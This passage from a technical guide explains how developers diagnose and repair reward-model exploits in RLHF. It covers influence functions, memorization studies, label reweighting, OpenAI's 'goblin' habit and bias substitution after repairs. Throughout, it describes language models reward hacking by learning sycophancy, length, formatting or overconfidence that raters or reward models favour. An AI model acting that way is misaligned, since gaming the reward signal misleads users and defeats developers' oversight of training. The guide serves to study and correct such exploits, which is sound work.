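| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest dose in the table is at most about 500 pairs, which would be easy to miss in a frequency count. If 30% of both preferred and rejected responses already had lists, adding 0.70% of pairs in which only the preferred response has a list would change the shares to just 30.5% and 29.8%.

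Faulty labels in ordinary data would probably do less damage. The added pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and no other comparisons contained evidence against the format.

The 57.5% in the first row is weak evidence that some bias remains after every example of a format is deleted, though Zhang and colleagues also draw that conclusion from it. With 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely distinguishable from an even split, and when they deleted formatted responses in a later experiment, the exploit rate for bold was 49.0%. If some bias did remain, that would suggest it came from the base model, since no label could have taught a preference for bold.

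### Scoring each label's influence

Finding a few hundred labels among tens of thousands takes a more sensitive method. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on a small trusted set, made up of comparisons whose labels the developer has good reason to believe, would change if one training label counted slightly more or less. Retraining once for every label would measure the change exactly but take far too much computation, so the method uses calculus to estimate it.

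Let $\theta$ stand for the reward model's parameters and $\ell_i$ for its loss on comparison $i$. Training finds the $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss over all $n$ comparisons. If comparison $i$ receives a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the loss on this comparison rises fastest, so extra weight pushes the parameters the other way. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other labels hold the parameters in place, and the push moves them less. Combining this shift with the gradient of the trusted set's loss gives the label's influence:

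$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

A positive influence means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set. Deleting the label is the same as setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so it should lower the trusted loss by about $I_i/n$.

As an example, suppose a reward model has a single parameter, its bonus for flattery, and trains on 100 pairs that differ only in flattery. Raters chose the flattering version in 60 of them. The best-fitting bonus is 0.41, which gives the flattering version a 0.6 probability of being chosen. The gradient is $0.6-1=-0.4$ for a label that favors flattery and 0.6 for a label against it, and the curvature is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. If the trusted labels split evenly, the gradient of the trusted loss is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. A label for flattery then has an influence of $0.1\times0.4/0.24$, or 0.167, and a label against it has an influence of −0.25.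 The formula predicts that deleting one label for flattery will lower the trusted loss by 0.00167. Refitting the bonus to the other 99 labels lowers it by 0.00165.

All 60 labels for flattery get the same positive influence score, whether the raters were biased or were indifferent and chose flattery 60 times by chance. Influence scores show which labels pushed the reward model towards the exploit, but they can't distinguish rater bias from estimation error. To tell the two apart, the developer has to show the same comparisons to held-out raters.

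The trusted set also has to be free of the bias. If its labels favor flattery 60% of the time too, the gradient of its loss is $0.6-0.6=0$, and every training label gets a score of zero. If they favor it 70% of the time, the signs reverse and the labels against flattery look harmful.

### Making the calculation affordable

Real reward models have far too many parameters to calculate the Hessian directly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained about 42 million parameters, so theirs would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation called DataInf:

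$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_iv_i^{\top}}{\lambda+v_i^{\top}v_i}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient for comparison $i$, $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Calculating influence with this formula requires only dot products between gradients, without building or inverting the Hessian.

The gradients are also hard to store, since 100,000 of them would take up 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffled each gradient's entries, flipped their signs at random and summed them in about 65,000 groups. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and cuts the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, but calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds, so trying another trusted set takes little extra time.

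The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to determine whether the scores are useful.

### Planted and natural biases

Min and colleagues first tested the method on biases they had planted. They took 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second set of 15,000, they reversed 4.17% to favor more sycophantic responses. They trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B and calculated each label's influence on a trusted set. The trusted set for length held 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response had won, and the one for sycophancy held 171 in which the less sycophantic response had won.

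They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Influence reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.616 and 0.585 for the best of four simpler scores based on the reward model's confidence. Influence also detected more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

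There were still many false alarms. To catch 80% of the reversed length labels, a developer would also have to flag about 34% of the untouched ones. Only about one in seven flagged labels would be reversed, and for sycophancy only about one in 16. A high score therefore justifies examining a label but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

Min and colleagues also reversed the highest-scoring labels and retrained. When they reversed as many labels as they had planted to favor length, accuracy on the trusted set rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% they got with the original labels. But they had used the same trusted set to choose which labels to reverse. On comparisons in which the longer response had won, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 40.8%. Across both kinds of comparison, even the reward model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time, no better than guessing.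 The corrections may just have taught the reward model to prefer shorter responses. A developer should check the result on separate comparisons, including some in which the better response has the feature.

Researchers know which labels are wrong when they plant the bias themselves, but not when it occurs naturally. Min and colleagues therefore had four people, two of them authors, judge unaltered comparisons without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels ranked by influence as most harmful for length, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

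These results show that the method finds doubtful labels in real data, but not that the raters were biased. Random mistakes sometimes favor the longer response too, and a search for labels that wrongly favor length will find them. The developer should also search for mistakes that favor shorter responses. If there are about as many of those, the mistakes are more likely to be random label noise.

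The results depended heavily on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, so the reversed labels mostly got lower scores than the untouched ones. With short winning responses from a different dataset, the AUC was 0.620. About 50 suitable comparisons were enough for accurate detection. A developer could afford to have informed evaluators label that many, using prompts and responses similar to those in the training data.

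### Shortcuts spread across the whole dataset

Some exploits come from patterns across many labels rather than from a small group of faulty ones. In the PRISM dataset, about 1,400 people rated replies from 21 language models and preferred some models to others. A reward model could learn to reward the style of the popular models instead of the qualities that made them popular.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts by leaving data out. They trained 25 reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, each on a different selection of raters, so that 20 models saw any given comparison in training and five did not. A comparison's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models gave to the rater's choice, minus the average that the other five gave to it. A high score means that the models could fit the label but could not have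 predicted it from the rest of the data. The researchers then examined which features were associated with high scores.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned which models usually won, and they memorized the exceptions. In a second dataset, called Community, one language model wrote all the responses, and the reward models relied on a different shortcut. Memorization was high for raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. These raters didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed.

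The reward models also relied too heavily on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They often had to memorize the training labels where raters had chosen a brief answer or a refusal. Those labels should have corrected the problem, but the models still tended to favor the longer or more compliant response on comparisons outside the training data. A developer who checks a reward model only on its training comparisons could therefore miss the exploit.

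Correcting individual labels won't fix this kind of problem, because the labels may all be sound. In PRISM, more comparisons between responses from the same language model could help separate style from quality.

The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary reward model memorizes, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data even though accuracy on unseen comparisons peaked after one. They also stress that their results are associations and don't show what causes memorization.

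### Correcting the data and retraining

Once the developer has a list of suspect labels, the simplest remedy is to delete them, but this can remove a lot of useful data. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every comparison that contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their dataset. The exploit rate fell from 89.0% to 49.0% for bold and from 92.5% to 52.5% for lists, but accuracy fell by about 4 to 8 points in each of the four categories of a general benchmark. They didn't train a reward model on a random 43% of the data, which would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from having fewer comparisons.

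Changing the weight of each comparison is less drastic. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a method closely related to influence functions to estimate how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the behavior of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. They then reweighted the comparisons so that the model would rely less on style, swapped the labels on the 5.3% that received negative weights, and retrained it.

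On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct answer had it. The researchers had also used RM-Bench to determine the weights, so a second benchmark gives a fairer check, though they had consulted that one too when choosing their settings. Accuracy on the second benchmark fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

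The weights seemed to correct for numbered lists, bullets and headings as well as length. But among comparisons whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, the weights' correlations with these formatting features almost disappeared. Without this control, the researchers would have missed that the reweighting mainly corrected for length.

It also reduced accuracy on safe requests, where a full answer should beat a refusal, from 96.3% to 52.2% when the full answer had the more elaborate style. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small class of training comparisons in which a short refusal had lost, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. A label that favors a full answer over a short refusal can look like length bias even when it is correct, so people should read a sample of the suspect comparisons before anyone changes the labels.

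The same weights also reduced the bias in reward models built on smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2, and to some extent in one built on Llama 3.1. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data, not just the quirks of one base model.

An exploit that shrinks after reweighting didn't necessarily come from the labels. For example, giving more weight to comparisons that the shorter response won would counteract a preference for length even if the reward model inherited it from the base model. For a stricter test, the developer can have informed evaluators relabel the suspect comparisons and a random sample of the same size, then retrain once with each set of corrections. If correcting the suspect labels shrinks the exploit much more than correcting the random sample does, mistakes in the suspect labels probably contributed to it.

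Even after a successful correction, optimization may find other exploits, as it did in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons targeting known exploits to about 30,000 original ones. When they tuned a language model against the retrained reward model, the language model's reward kept rising while its score on an outside test rose and then fell, as before. But most of the exploits were different, so continued reward hacking didn't mean the earlier corrections had failed.

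### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd habit in its models. After it launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models repeatedly used both words in metaphors. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the kinds of responses where it was most common. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

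The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To find out whether training had amplified the habit, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That figure shows how widespread the preference was, but not how large. The outputs also weren't counterfactual pairs, so those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness.

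OpenAI applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions during training. Later training could reinforce the habit because OpenAI reused its models' outputs as training examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

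In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not be enough if its effects are already in the next model's training data.

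OpenAI's evidence points to a particular reward signal, but it doesn't show why that signal favored goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether the signal came from human comparisons, a language model following written criteria, or something else. If people supplied the labels, they may have liked the creatures themselves or playful writing that happened to include them. The preference could also have come from a base model or a handful of examples. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the labels behind the signal, if there were any, and held-out raters' choices between metaphors with and without goblins.

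## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

No single test identifies the cause of an exploit. A flat learning curve, for example, could result from biased raters, a bias in the base model, or a feature that really improves responses. But causes that give the same result on one test usually give different results on another, so a few well-chosen tests can quickly narrow down the possible causes.

### What each cause predicts

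The table shows what to expect from each cause acting alone, if the test is precise enough to detect it. "Informed relabeling" includes retraining, with fresh ordinary labels as the control. "Spread" means disagreement among ensemble members trained on different samples of the comparisons. Within a column, cells with the same letter look alike.

| Cause | Held-out raters | Informed relabeling | More ordinary labels | Spread | New base model |
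|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Don't favor the feature (A) | No extra effect (A) | Exploit shrinks (A) | High (A) | Exploit may change (A) |
| Inherited bias | Don't favor it (A) | No extra effect (A) | Shrinks slowly (A) or persists (B) | Low (B) | Exploit changes (A) |
| Rater bias | Favor it (B) | Exploit shrinks (B) | Persists or grows (B) | Low (B) | Little change (B) |
| Random label noise | Don't favor it (A) | Exploit may shrink (B) | Exploit shrinks (A) | High (A) | Exploit may change (A) |
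| Legitimate preference | Favor it (B) | No extra effect (A) | Persists or grows (B) | Low (B) | Little change (B) |

Four pairs of causes are especially easy to confuse:

| Causes | Tests on which they look alike | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Rater bias and legitimate preference | All except informed relabeling | Informed evaluators' choices |
| Estimation error and random label noise | All except informed relabeling | Showing raters the same pairs twice |
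| Estimation error and inherited bias | Held-out raters, relabeling, often more labels | Spread, then a new base model at two dataset sizes |
| Inherited bias and rater bias | Spread, often more labels | Held-out raters |

The table includes random label noise because, until it averages out, it has the same effect as a smaller dataset. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random halves any small preference in them, and detecting a preference half as large takes about four times as many labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of learning from human feedback, reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels. Overoptimization appeared at 25% but not below, and the paper concluded that noise caused most of it.

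Coste and colleagues added 25% label noise when they reproduced Gao and colleagues' results, because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see with their limited best-of-N sampling. The original experiment found overoptimization without label noise, so noise makes it easier to trigger but isn't necessary for it.

### Choosing the next test

The easiest checks use data the developer already has. Scoring counterfactual pairs shows whether the reward model favors the suspected feature, and counting how often the feature appears in preferred and rejected responses shows whether the model could have learned that preference from the labels.

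The test with held-out raters should come next, because it divides the possible causes into two groups and costs little. *AlpacaFarm* paid crowdworkers $0.25 per comparison, aiming for about $15 an hour. At that price, 400 judgments cost $100.

If held-out raters favor the feature, the main question is whether they should. Informed evaluators can answer it by judging the same counterfactual pairs. This doesn't require training another reward model, but it is expensive. At the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its experts, and assuming five minutes per pair, 400 judgments cost about $8,300.

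If held-out raters don't favor the feature, the developer can next run tests that need only computing time. Training one reward model on a quarter of the existing comparisons and another on half shows whether the exploit was already shrinking as data accumulated. Together, the two runs process less data than one full run. Training a small ensemble and retraining from a new base model then help separate estimation error from bias inherited from the base model.

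Buying more ordinary labels should come last. Quadrupling a dataset of 40,000 comparisons takes another 120,000, or $30,000 at the same price.

An unclear result from the held-out raters, such as 55% with a margin of error of 5 points, leaves both branches of the diagnosis open. Collecting a few hundred more judgments then takes less work than following both branches.

### When agreeing results count for little

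Several tests can point to the same wrong cause if one fault affects all of them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether flattery improves responses or raters merely overrate it, and the original labels, held-out raters and an A/B test with users all favor flattery. People who overrate flattery would favor it in every test, so all three results are about equally likely under both explanations and together provide almost no evidence for either. The developer might instead assume that the results are independent and that each is four times as likely if flattery improves responses. The results would then wrongly appear to favor that explanation by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

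The bias that original and held-out raters share may be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that vendors may move the same workers between preference ranking and safety labeling, which can involve distressing material. Strain from one task could then affect judgments in the other. Held-out raters hired through the same vendor might be under the same strain as the original raters, so their agreement with the original labels could be misleading. No data supports this hypothesis, but hiring some held-out raters through a different vendor is an inexpensive precaution.

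Tests that involve no new people can also share a fault. For example, a persistent bias in the base model can make both the learning curve and the ensemble point to biased raters. Before counting two results as separate evidence, the developer should ask what single fault could explain both if the favored diagnosis were wrong. The next test should distinguish that fault from the favored diagnosis. Here that means asking held-out raters or changing the base model, because another ensemble built on the same base would probably give the same result.

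### Varying labels, dataset size and base model together

A crossed experiment tests every combination of several possible causes. The developer trains reward models with ordinary or informed labels, on a smaller or larger dataset, and from one of two base models. That makes eight conditions, or 24 training runs if each condition uses three random seeds. The ordinary and informed labels must cover the same pairs, and the larger dataset must contain the smaller one. The developer then measures each model's exploit rate and average score difference on the same set of counterfactual pairs.

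A language model unrelated to either base should write those pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the source of their training data. If the rewriting model came from the same family as one of the bases, this preference could distort the comparison.

Christian and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, in which they varied the base model, the preference dataset and the number of comparisons. But the two public datasets they used contained different pairs, so they didn't test whether better-informed labels on the same pairs would have helped.

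In a simulation, Sun and colleagues varied both the label error rate, from 5% to 38%, and the size of the dataset, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated annotators made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality, but those mistakes didn't favor any feature. The experiment therefore covers random label noise but not rater bias.

Informed labels for the larger dataset are the most expensive part. A developer can start with four conditions, a baseline and three others that each change one thing. Here are two cases with invented exploit rates:

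| Condition | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78% | 78% |
| Four times the data | 76% | 60% |
| Informed labels on the same pairs | 55% | 76% |
| Another base model | 74% | 75% |

The first case points to the raters. With 400 counterfactual pairs, the margin of error on 78% is about 4 points, so the drops to 76% and 74% could be chance, but the drop to 55% could not. A legitimate preference wouldn't explain that drop, because informed evaluators would have shared it and kept the rate high. The developer should still run the control with fresh ordinary labels, in case the original ones favored the feature by accident.

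The second case points to scarcity. Extra data from the same raters lowered the rate by 18 points, while better labels barely changed it. Random label noise is a weaker explanation, because informed evaluators are usually more consistent, so relabeling should have helped if noise were the cause. The four numbers would be the same if both base models leaned toward the feature and that leaning faded with more labels. Held-out raters couldn't distinguish this from ordinary scarcity, since they wouldn't favor the feature in either case, but more labels would fix both problems.

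If none of the changes affects the rate, either the feature is a real improvement or the two base models share a lasting preference for it. Informed evaluators' choices on the counterfactual pairs would show which explanation is right.

Changing one thing at a time works less well when several causes are present. In the running example, the reward model adds an average of 0.90 for the feature, of which 0.41 comes from the raters, 0.35 from estimation error and 0.14 from the base model or limited capacity. Suppose the score difference is normally distributed across pairs, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

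| Causes removed | Average score difference | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 99% |
| Rater bias | 0.49 | 89% |
| Estimation error | 0.55 | 92% |
| Both | 0.14 | 64% |

Removing both causes lowers the exploit rate by 35 points, but removing either one alone lowers it by 10 points or less, which could make both seem unimportant. The average score differences are easier to interpret, because removing one cause lowers them by the same amount whether or not the other is present. When the baseline rate is close to 100%, the developer should rely on those differences and include the condition that removes both causes.

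### A small preference that optimization amplifies

A reward model can accurately learn a small rater preference, and the tuned language model can still show the preferred feature in the large majority of its responses. Suppose raters choose the flattering version 55% of the time when 50% would be right, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.20. Optimization at $\beta=10$ then raises the flattering share of responses from 50% to 88%, as in the earlier calculation.

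The effect of an exploit also depends on how the language model behaved before optimization. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the share of sycophantic responses contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original share. If only 1% of responses are sycophantic at first, the same reward and $\beta=10$ raise the share to just 7%. Two developers who start from different language models could therefore use the same reward model and disagree about whether it has a serious exploit.

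It is tempting to ask what percentage of the problem comes from the raters and what percentage from optimization. Both causes together raise the flattering share from 50% to 88%, or by 38 points. Weakening optimization to $\beta=1$ leaves 55%, while removing the raters' preference leaves 50% at any $\beta$. The split depends on which the developer removes first:

| Removed first | Points attributed to the raters | Points attributed to optimization |
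|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 38 | 0 |
| Strong optimization | 5 | 33 |

The raters get either all of the blame or about an eighth of it, depending on the order in which the causes are considered. Financial analysts have the same problem when they divide an investment's return among several decisions. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which the factor added first gets all the credit and the next gets none. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that every order gives parts that add up exactly to the total. Adding up to the total is therefore no evidence that a split is right.

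A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. With $k$ causes, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$S$ runs over all sets of causes that don't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is how much the problem shrinks when the developer removes the causes in $S$. In the example, the raters' share is the average of 38 and 5 points, or about 57% of the total, and optimization's share is 43%. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) notes that the number of combinations can grow as $2^n$ with the number of causes. Three causes give eight combinations, all of which the full crossed experiment would cover.

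Averaging removes the effect of the arbitrary order, but the average doesn't predict what a repair will do. Correcting the raters' preference would remove all 38 points, not just 57% of them. Developers deciding what to fix should compare the measured results of each possible change, including any loss of quality, rather than percentages of blame.

### Why a successful repair is only partial confirmation

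A successful repair supports a diagnosis only if it would have failed under the other explanations. Many repairs would work whatever the cause. For example, subtracting points for every extra word makes responses shorter whether the reward model's preference for length came from raters, too few labels or the base model.

Fein and colleagues developed a more precise repair with the same limitation. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short responses to the same prompts, found the direction of the average difference, and removed that direction just before the model calculates its score. They also classify reward model biases by whether a simple correction like this works. A successful correction would show that the reward model represents the bias in a simple form, but not how the model acquired it.

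Informed relabeling is more useful for diagnosis because it changes only the labels. Even after the exploit rate falls on the original counterfactual pairs, the tuned language model may exploit something else.

### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study repairs that reduce one bias but cause optimization to exploit another. They distinguish this outcome from success and from overcorrection, in which the repair removes something useful and lowers true quality without affecting other irrelevant features. They prove that a developer can't always tell these outcomes apart using a fixed test set, even if they know the true quality of every response in it.

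The proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, where only quality matters. The repair removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the repaired model no longer relies on length and passes.

Language models differ, however, in which features go together in their responses. In the proof, the features are normally distributed, and rewarding one also raises any feature that is positively correlated with it. When the developer stops rewarding length, each other feature therefore changes by minus its correlation with length, times a constant that depends on the strength of optimization. With that constant set to 1, four language models give four outcomes:

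| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set and both versions of the reward model are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is the same too. (Confidence falls in the substitution row because the definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature. If its correlation with length were −0.5, it would rise by 0.5.)

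The proof depends on the test responses differing from the language model's own. If the test responses were sampled from the language model, a developer could estimate the changes by reweighting them with the $e^{\beta r}$ rule. This estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favors responses that are rare in the sample.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that favored triple spaces. For every 100 tokens in a response, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its reward. They ran each setting four times with different seeds.

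| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't change much. But on open-ended questions, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Tuning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about the same, so ordinary tuning didn't cause the wider gap. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

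Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models. They didn't test whether the tuned model's reward depended more on confidence. Most of the wider gap between stated confidence and accuracy came from lower accuracy, as confidence rose by only 4 points. The penalty might also have damaged the model's answers in some other way. The 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that optimization shifted from length to confidence.

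They also retested published repairs by having five reward models pick the best of 64 responses. One repair estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the result. Across responses to many different prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the correlation for one Qwen-based model went from 0.065 to −0.138. After adjustment for length, that model's picks won only 48.2% of comparisons with its picks from before the repair. Another reward model's accuracy on math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, though two of the five improved slightly on the open-ended prompts.

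A developer therefore has to optimize again after a repair and examine the new outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing outputs from language models tuned before and after the repair is enough to distinguish the outcomes, provided that the developer measures true quality and all the irrelevant features that might change. Nobody can list every such feature, so the comparison can rule out substitution only among the features measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different lineage. None of the 30 publications they surveyed reported enough evidence to certify a repair as successful.

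Two precautions make the comparison more informative:

- **Match the strength of optimization.** A repair that halves all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged, but it weakens optimization at the same settings. As with the penalty on ensemble disagreement, the developer should compare tuned models at similar KL divergences.
- **Try partial repairs if quality falls.** If removing half of the length bonus improves quality and removing all of it doesn't, the full repair went too far. If no partial repair helps, length was probably a sign of something useful, such as a more complete answer.

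### What to buy after each diagnosis

**For estimation error**, the developer should collect comparisons relevant to the exploited feature, mostly from the tuned language model's outputs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested ways to choose which comparisons to label, and the best methods came from D-optimal design, a classical statistical approach that picks the batch expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. The paper recommends labeling small batches and retraining after each one. This is practical when the reward model is a small network on top of fixed text representations, because training on 10,000 labels then takes only minutes. Retraining a large reward model that often would take much more compute.

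**For bias inherited from the base model**, the money should go to training on a different base model or collecting balanced pairs, unless the base swap showed that additional ordinary labels close the gap.

**For rater bias**, the developer needs informed labels, or ordinary raters with better instructions and evidence. Having people judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote may also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people who rate responses to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken belief will favor agreement.

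If better labels are unavailable, a penalty on agreement can keep tuning from making a language model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does this. For example, if every response that agrees with the user's mistake scores 0.41 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.41. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, though, and optimization could exploit the detector's errors too.

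If the cause is random label noise, more ordinary labels will eventually fix the problem, but clearer instructions or a second vote on close pairs may cost less. If the feature reflects a legitimate preference, the reward model needs no repair. The developer may still want to limit how strongly optimization amplifies the feature, since something that improves some responses can be tiresome in all of them.

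### When to stop testing

Further tests are worth paying for only if their results could change what the developer buys. If the remaining explanations are too little preference data and a base-model leaning that fades with more data, the remedy for both is more labels, so telling them apart has little practical value. Testing should also stop when the next test costs more than trying the likely repair.

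At that point, it is often better to collect a small set of well-informed labels, because they help under several diagnoses. They can correct biased labels, add evidence about a rare feature and counteract an inherited leaning. They can also show that the feature was a real improvement. A few hundred comparisons may be enough for a narrow exploit, since Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' preference for vague answers and jargon by adding 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature.

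The set should include counterfactual pairs, unedited responses from the tuned language model, and some ordinary pairs in which the better response has the feature. Without the ordinary pairs, the reward model might learn to penalize the feature everywhere. The developer should train on about half the set and keep the rest for testing, with no prompt appearing in both halves. If the reward model fits the training half but still favors the feature in the test half, it has memorized the new labels without learning the general rule. The developer should then add more varied prompts before paying for more labels on the existing prompts.
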